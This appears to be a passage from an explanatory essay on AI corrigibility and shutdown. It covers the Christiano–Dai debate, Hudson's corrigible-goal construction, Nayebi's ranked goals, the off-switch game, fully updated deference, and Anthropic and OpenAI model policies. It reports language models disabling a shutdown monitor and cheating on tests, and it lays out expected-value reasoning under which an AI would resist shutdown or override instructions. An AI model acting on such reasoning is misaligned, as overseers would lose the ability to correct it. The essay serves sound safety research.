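An agent usually has reason to build successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent would instead build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that roughly corrigible agents should become more corrigible over time.

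Suppose an agent is wrong about 20% of what its overseer wants, and each new version adds two percentage points of error. Without correction, the error reaches 60% after twenty versions. If people and the agent together remove half of the existing error with each version, it falls towards 4%.

Relying on overseers' correction works only while correction remains possible. Christiano acknowledged that a large enough change could destroy an agent's corrigibility, so that its overseers could no longer repair it. He also granted that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else a system learns. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the agent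 reasoned, rather than a principle it would reconsider.

Accepting correction only as a means to another goal is more fragile. An agent that nearly shares its overseer's long-term values might welcome correction while the two agree, but even a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary.

### Postponing the question of values

If Christiano's argument is right, a developer does not have to work out what the officials would value after long reflection. The agent can run the job-training program for a year, tell the officials who gained and who lost, and end it if they change their minds. The officials can reflect in whatever way they choose, so nobody has to pick a procedure for them. Christiano thought the first systems would only need to be close enough to corrigible, and would not need to share humanity's values or philosophical views exactly.

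However, Hudson warns that an agent can do significant damage before anybody asks it to change. The officials may later regret funding the program, but that won't return the money to people who lost $5,000 in its first year. The officials also have to notice that something needs correcting, and much of what they know about the program comes from the agent.

### Can a deceived user tell who is in control?

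In a 2019 online exchange, Wei Dai and Issa Rice pressed Christiano on what he meant by the user's short-term preferences. Christiano said he meant something like making the user money while keeping them in control of it, or acquiring "flexible influence" they could later use however they wanted. He did not mean an instruction like "start a car company", given because the user had heard that car companies are profitable.

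Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used the term narrowly when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow examples described a training step, in which a model learns from its overseer without being meant to surpass them. He said the AI that people finally used would have learned from an even smarter AI.

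He also said that corrigibility concerns users' preferences-on-reflection rather than their preferences-as-elicited (what they say they want now), because users can't always tell whether they are in control. For example, an official might see only figures that the agent has selected. If asked today, the official would say that they are well informed and that the agent should carry on. After reading the full logs, the same official might say that they had been neither informed nor in control. An agent that satisfied only the first answer could take control away from the official while letting them feel they still had it.

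Rice tried to clear up the confusion by listing six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long". Christiano's replies show which of them he had in mind:

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI optimizes | A person's estimate of how good the next action is | The future as a whole, according to some goal | Short |
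| Reflection | What the person wants now | What they would want after much more thought | Long |
| Search | The AI misses less obvious consequences | The AI finds them | Depends on the AI's ability |
| Target | Whatever the person wants | The particular things the person wants | Either |
| Explanation | The person can understand the AI's reasons unaided | The person can evaluate the reasons with AI help | Not part of the definition |

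Another participant objected that an AI serving people's preferences about the near future would give them candy, since they enjoy the taste and avoid candy only for long-term reasons. Christiano answered that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences, so someone who cares about their health already prefers not to eat the candy now.

Rice still thought that an AI that did what its user would want on reflection would often displease the user in the present, because people change their minds when they reflect. Dai added that such an AI might resist a shutdown command, and Christiano acknowledged that developers may want to enforce corrigibility whatever people would prefer on reflection.

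Dai also thought the AI would have more to learn than Christiano's argument suggested. Even if it easily learned that the user wants to be able to correct it, it could misjudge how the user would reflect, and so wrongly conclude that they wouldn't want this after thinking it over. It could also reflect on behalf of the wrong person. Dai hadn't seen anyone argue that these things were easy to learn. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and thought developers were most likely to fail there.

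### Respecting mistakes in a competitive world

The exchange grew out of Christiano's "strategy-stealing" assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, and so keep their share of it. Dai argued that corrigibility undermines this assumption. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and pursues them directly, especially if unaligned systems exploit those mistakes. And if the AI can use only strategies that its user understands, it can't copy a superhuman one.

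A small disadvantage can add up. Suppose an unaligned AI and a person's corrigible AI start with equal resources, and the unaligned AI's resources grow by 10% a year while the corrigible AI's grow by 8%. After fifty years, the person's share of the total will have fallen from half to about 29%.

Christiano's broad reading of short-term preferences avoids much of this loss, because a user can want useful resources without knowing which ones will prove useful. But the AI then has to judge which ones will, and the user can't check that judgment. An AI that relies only on judgments its user can check is easier to correct but probably less competitive.

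### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers should aim only at corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Harms expects this to be almost the only useful goal that gives an agent no reason to protect the goal from change, since the goal includes helping the designated people replace it if they want to.

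Harms agrees with Christiano that nearly corrigible systems may help people make them more corrigible. But he does not expect corrigibility to emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. If a system has goals besides corrigibility, each of them gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and these reasons could eventually outweigh its corrigibility. Harms also sees some reason to expect nearly corrigible systems to become less corrigible as they learn, and he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger.

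He also hasn't found a satisfactory definition of the goal. He proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility in *0. CAST* (2024), but later added a note that it had "failed catastrophically". The measure would have given an agent an incentive to ruin the universe, partly by becoming incorrigible and taking over the Earth. Other researchers doubt the strategy itself. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at the same institute, is skeptical that aiming at corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt.

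### Hudson's construction

Hudson, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts with an ordinary goal and modifies it. The agent first gets the option of refusing any update, including a shutdown request, at no cost. Its reward for an action is then

Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

where Q is the long-run reward it predicts under the original goal if it takes the action and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about the reward for its current action.

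Suppose an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown signal. It can go straight across or first make a detour to press a button that disables the signal. If it refuses updates, it gets a reward of 10 for the direct route and 9 for the detour. Accepting updates adds a bonus of 0.1, which makes the direct route worth 10.1 and the detour 9.1. The agent therefore goes directly and shuts down if asked. It gains nothing by disabling the signal, because its reward is already calculated as if it could ignore the signal.

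Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the change. The proof of corrigibility assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The performance result also assumes that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same actions. The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so. An extension makes an agent's successors corrigible too, but only if somebody can identify the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

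Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their prompts. The models had to pass programming tests that could be passed only by cheating, and they were informed that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The new goal made them much easier to correct. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time under the original goal and 1.0% under the new one. But the new goal did not reduce cheating, which occurred in 87.0% of cases under the original goal and 92.2% under the new one.

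In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) also want an agent to keep people informed enough that they can request shutdown when shutdown would help. Hudson leaves this to the original goal. If the job-training agent's original goal is to win approval for its reports, the new goal will make it accept retraining but won't make it mention the 199 discarded tests that would show why it needs retraining.

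### Nayebi's ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of them, with weights far enough apart that lower-priority goals can't outweigh higher ones.

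Nayebi proved that, for a single decision and with suitable weights, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and says only true things. For example, suppose task value runs from −1 to 1 and the weights, from highest to lowest, are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which loses the agent 20 points. It could gain at most 19 points in return (12 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task), so it waits.

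A second theorem extends this to several rounds and allows for errors in learning the goals. In the 2025 version, its conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward one round later less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. With such steep discounting, the theorem's limit on the chance of failure is over a billion times looser for ten rounds than for one. It therefore guarantees little about an agent that works on a project for months.

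Even the result for a single decision relies on a narrow definition of truthfulness, under which an agent is fully truthful if every sentence it says is true. The job-training report would meet this definition despite what it leaves out.

Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can satisfy the shutdown conditions and still do more harm than good on average, or do good while violating them. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi borrows two assumptions from Carey and Everitt. One is that shutting down immediately does no harm on average. The other, called vigilance, is that the person switches the agent off whenever their evidence suggests its action would be worse than shutdown. An official who reads a striking result without wondering how many tests the agent ran is not vigilant. The guarantee therefore depends on a slightly idealized overseer, who may lack information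 but draws the right conclusions from what they have.

### How little idealization is enough?

Obeying a stop command requires almost no idealization. The agent has to recognize the command and know who may give it, but it doesn't have to predict what anyone would think later. Somebody still has to choose who holds this authority, and Hudson notes that those people could redirect an agent from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. An AI that enforces a treaty can't take corrections from either party, so Christiano suggested that it could answer to a court, which people would then have to design.

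Keeping overseers properly informed requires a little more than their present satisfaction, because they may be satisfied with an agent that has misled them. A developer could show a sample of officials the complete logs and ask whether the report had misled them. Most would probably say yes within an hour, whatever way they chose to reflect, and the developer could train the agent on their answers. This idealizes the officials' knowledge without idealizing their values.

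Keeping people in control is much harder to define over several years. Suppose the agent tells the officials true success stories for years, and this leads them to stop caring about the people who lost money. Complete logs would show which stories the officials had heard, but not whether the agent had informed or manipulated them. To settle that, someone has to judge which influences the officials would accept on reflection, and corrigibility was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

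Corrigibility with informed overseers is probably enough for an agent that makes reversible decisions and leaves records people can inspect, but it is not enough for one that manages someone's resources for decades or gradually shapes the views of the people who are supposed to correct it.

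## What should an AI do when predicted considered judgment conflicts with an actual instruction?

Suppose people order an AI to shut down, but the AI predicts that on reflection they would want it to keep running. Wei Dai raised this case in the 2019 exchange with Christiano and pointed out that the AI would resist whether its prediction was right or wrong.

More ordinary requests can raise the same conflict. Say a user tells an AI assistant to cash in his $40,000 retirement account and put the money into his sister's new restaurant. The assistant has read a year of his messages and predicts that he will probably regret this. It warns him, and he repeats the instruction.

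A wrong prediction does more damage in the shutdown case, because if the AI wrongly keeps running, people lose their means of correcting that mistake and any later ones. When the assistant wrongly leaves the money where it is, the user can still call the bank himself in the morning.

### Five policies

| Policy | Shutdown order | Restaurant | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the instruction | The AI shuts down | The assistant sends the money | It carries out mistakes that a short warning would have prevented |
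| Act on the prediction | The AI keeps running | The money stays put | Nobody can correct a wrong prediction |
| Explain and ask | The AI describes what shutdown would cost, then follows the answer | The assistant explains the risks, then follows the answer | It takes time, and the AI can slant the explanation |
| Refuse but don't override | The AI won't help with the shutdown but doesn't block it | The assistant won't send the money, but the user still can | A refusal becomes a veto if only the AI can do the job |
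| Act only when both agree | Depends on what happens without agreement | The money stays put | It favors whoever prefers the default |

Explaining and asking suits the restaurant case, because a minute's delay does little harm and the user may learn something. It suits the shutdown case less well, because operators who suspect tampering shouldn't have to hear the AI's case for staying on. The AI could instead shut down at once and log its objections. An AI that knows its user well could also word its explanation to get the answer it had predicted.

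If shutdown requires the AI's agreement, the AI has a veto over it. If the AI instead stops unless everybody wants it to continue, people can always stop it. Even then, stopping may do harm, for instance if the AI is controlling a hospital ventilator. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. It also drops the usual rule that an AI must not cause a shutdown request, since an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

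### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an AI that cares only about what people really want can still have a reason to obey a stop order. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and let the person decide whether to press the off switch.

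Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows U and presses the switch exactly when U is negative, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the person will stop the action only when it would do harm. In general, the gain from waiting is

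Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and is positive if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

But if the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting immediately only if e is below 40%. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot 99% sure that its action is good would therefore wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

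Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about U increases the first term and so favors waiting. As the robot becomes certain, the first term shrinks to zero, and any remaining chance that the person will overrule it counts against waiting. A designer can't simply make the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use.

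The robot in this game obeys because the person's actual decision is evidence about what is good for them. It loses that reason once it expects to learn nothing from the decision. The reason can also weaken when the person and the AI have different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the game to such cases and found that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown.

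### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Yudkowsky's institute generalized this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want. A plan that fits the correct theory is worth 100, and any other plan is worth nothing, so acting on a guess is worth about 33. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue their goals without it, less efficiently, and achieve, say, 50. Shutdown looks better than guessing, but the AI could also stay on, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then achieve 100. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while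 it is still uncertain.

If one of the three theories is correct, the AI is right that people would get more of what they want by leaving it on. The danger is that all three could be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure of the color. It asks for their favorite color, hears "red", and has no further use for them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Carey, in which an AI with mistaken starting beliefs about people's values or rationality resists correction even though its designers built it to learn from people.

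The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-developed the off-switch game, replied to the objection in that 2022 post. He thought the paperclip example depended on an absurd starting assumption that gives zero probability to every goal except a few kinds of paperclip. A sensible design, he argued, would give some probability to what people actually want. If the AI then pursued a slightly different goal that still gave people 99.9% of the value possible, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

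Russell also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action. The AI should announce it and let people object, unless it is certain what they will decide or the observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Observing people while sitting on a railway track, for example, would not be guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected the goal it had reached by then to be disastrously wrong under any learning rule people currently know how to write. Russell compared finding a good learning rule to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is progress even if nobody has yet computed the root of a particular number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human values. But he thought that, although nobody would need to stop an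 AI built with a perfect rule, an AI whose rule was missing one line wouldn't let anyone add it.

Russell's reply seems stronger for simple wants than for considered judgment. An AI can learn somebody's favorite color by asking. To predict what they would want on reflection, it also needs the right theory of how they should reflect, and their behavior gives little evidence about that. An AI could study the job-training officials for years and never learn whether a year with the participants or a year in the finance ministry would improve their judgment. More observation wouldn't help if the AI's designers had left the right way of reflecting out of its theories.

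### When the AI is nearly certain

A developer might try to protect obedience by heavily penalizing an AI for wrongly overriding instructions. Suppose a correct override gains 1 and a wrong one loses 20. If the AI is 90% confident that it is right, the expected value of overriding is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it obeys. At 99% confidence, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79, so it overrides. The threshold for overriding is about 95% confidence. Raising the loss to 1,000 raises the threshold to 99.9%, which a capable enough AI might still reach.

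The AI should also count the instruction as evidence against its prediction. Suppose a correct override gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 20. If the AI and its overseers each judge such questions correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the AI is wrong in half of their disagreements, and overriding loses 9.5 on average. If the overseers are right only 90% of the time, the AI is right in about 92% of disagreements, but overriding still loses about 0.75. If the AI's own accuracy then rises to 99.9%, it is right in about 99% of disagreements and gains about 0.8 by overriding. An AI that counts instructions as evidence will therefore obey for longer as its accuracy improves, but will still override its overseers once it is accurate enough.

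The developer has to choose a policy before knowing whether the AI's confidence is justified, and a system that has learned distorted values may be as confident as a sound one. Suppose training distorts the values of 5% of systems, whose overrides of instructions are always wrong, while the overrides of the other 95% are always right. If a correct override gains 1 unit of value and a wrong one loses 20, allowing overrides is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 units on average. The developer should then forbid overrides, even though the sound systems' overrides would all be correct.

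The same reasoning supports enforcing corrigibility in every case, which Christiano told Dai developers might want to do. Christiano hoped that, without enforcement, an AI that resisted shutdown would either be doing what people would prefer on reflection or making a predictable mistake, which a smart enough AI might avoid. This is reassuring only if the AI has learned to reflect correctly on people's behalf, which Dai doubted.

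A large penalty for disobedience is not enough to enforce corrigibility, because enough expected benefit could outweigh it. Nayebi instead ranks the goals so that no gain in task value within the allowed range can make up for disobeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues for non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of a lower-ranked good outweighs any loss of a higher-ranked one. Under either approach, the AI will sometimes shut down when people really would have wanted it to continue. This drawback is worth accepting while nobody can reliably tell a sound system from a distorted one, though the case for accepting it weakens as methods for telling them apart improve.

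### The authority of an actual choice

So far the case for obedience has depended on the AI's chance of being wrong. But even if the assistant could predict the user's regret perfectly, many people would still think the retirement money is his to spend.

Consent authorizes an action in a way that a prediction of consent doesn't. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about political theory when he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation after reading the leaflet, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon still has to ask. If the patient is unconscious and the operation can't wait, the surgeon may rely on what the patient would probably want. Likewise, an AI has a much stronger case for acting on a prediction when nobody is available to answer than when somebody has just given an instruction.

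An actual choice has less authority when it depends on a factual error. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to cross a bridge that a bystander knows is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time for a warning, the bystander may pull the person back, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn the person and then let them decide. Philosophers use "soft paternalism" for interfering only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, and "hard paternalism" for overruling an informed, voluntary choice.

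Suppose the user doesn't know that taxes and penalties will take $12,000 of his savings. The assistant should hold the transfer until it has told him, because he meant to give his sister $40,000. If he still wants to go ahead, that reason for delay is gone. Now suppose he already knows all this, but the assistant predicts that in ten years he will care more about a comfortable retirement than about his sister's restaurant. That would be a change in his values, and the assistant has no obvious reason to put his future values ahead of his current ones.

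The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things that an AI might follow. In the restaurant case they come apart:

| What the AI follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Sends whatever is left of the $40,000 after tax |
| Intentions | Looks for a way to get $40,000 to the sister |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he knew about the tax and thought rationally about it |
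| Interests | Protects his retirement, perhaps whatever he wants |

Moving from instructions to intentions usually helps the user get what he asked for. Informed preferences are a kind of idealized judgment, but the assistant often doesn't have to guess them, because it can inform the user and ask what he wants. Acting on his interests against his informed wishes would be hard paternalism. Gabriel also lists moral values and revealed preferences, which people show through their behavior. Moral values matter because the user has authority over his own savings but not his sister's. If he told the assistant to take the money from her account, the assistant should refuse no matter how settled his wishes were.

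Overseers who order a shutdown have authority because somebody has given them the job of checking the AI, not because they own the consequences as the user owns his savings. Their order can also depend on a mistake. They may not realize, for example, that the AI is running a ventilator. But letting an AI postpone shutdown whenever it thought its overseers were mistaken would create a very large loophole. A hospital would do better to decide in advance how the AI hands over to a backup, and let it take only those steps before it stops.

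### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, favors explaining any disagreement and then complying when the matter is the user's own. For example, if a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

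The constitution treats oversight differently. Claude should prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight over its broader ethics, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Askell and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone intending it. This is the developer's argument about distorted systems, and it doesn't depend on the model doubting itself. The constitution doesn't ask for blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Claude may refuse to join projects it finds morally abhorrent and may object through legitimate channels, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotaging the work or trying to escape.

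OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised on October 29, 2026, addresses predicted judgment in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. Its example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". A model that privately settles what someone "really" wants would risk "paternalism or worse". The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

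Under this policy, GPT uses a prediction of considered judgment to decide what to bring up, then acts on the user's answer. OpenAI also requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI has separately explained that its goal is to benefit humanity, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. An AI with that goal could justify overriding an instruction by appealing to what humanity would want on reflection.

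The two companies have similar policies on both cases above. Claude or GPT should warn the user about the restaurant and, if he insists, generally do as he asks. Neither should resist a legitimate shutdown because it expects people to regret the shutdown. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The angry email is similarly easy, since asking "Are you sure?" is almost no trouble. A harder example would be an agent that has already asked twice, has a deadline in a minute, and has good evidence that its user is drunk.

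Both companies warn that their models may not behave as the documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In Hudson's experiment, models almost stopped disabling the monitor once their prompts described a corrigible goal, but those models were protecting only a programming task. A model that resisted because it believed its overseers would later thank it might respond differently to the same prompt, since it could see resistance as serving them.
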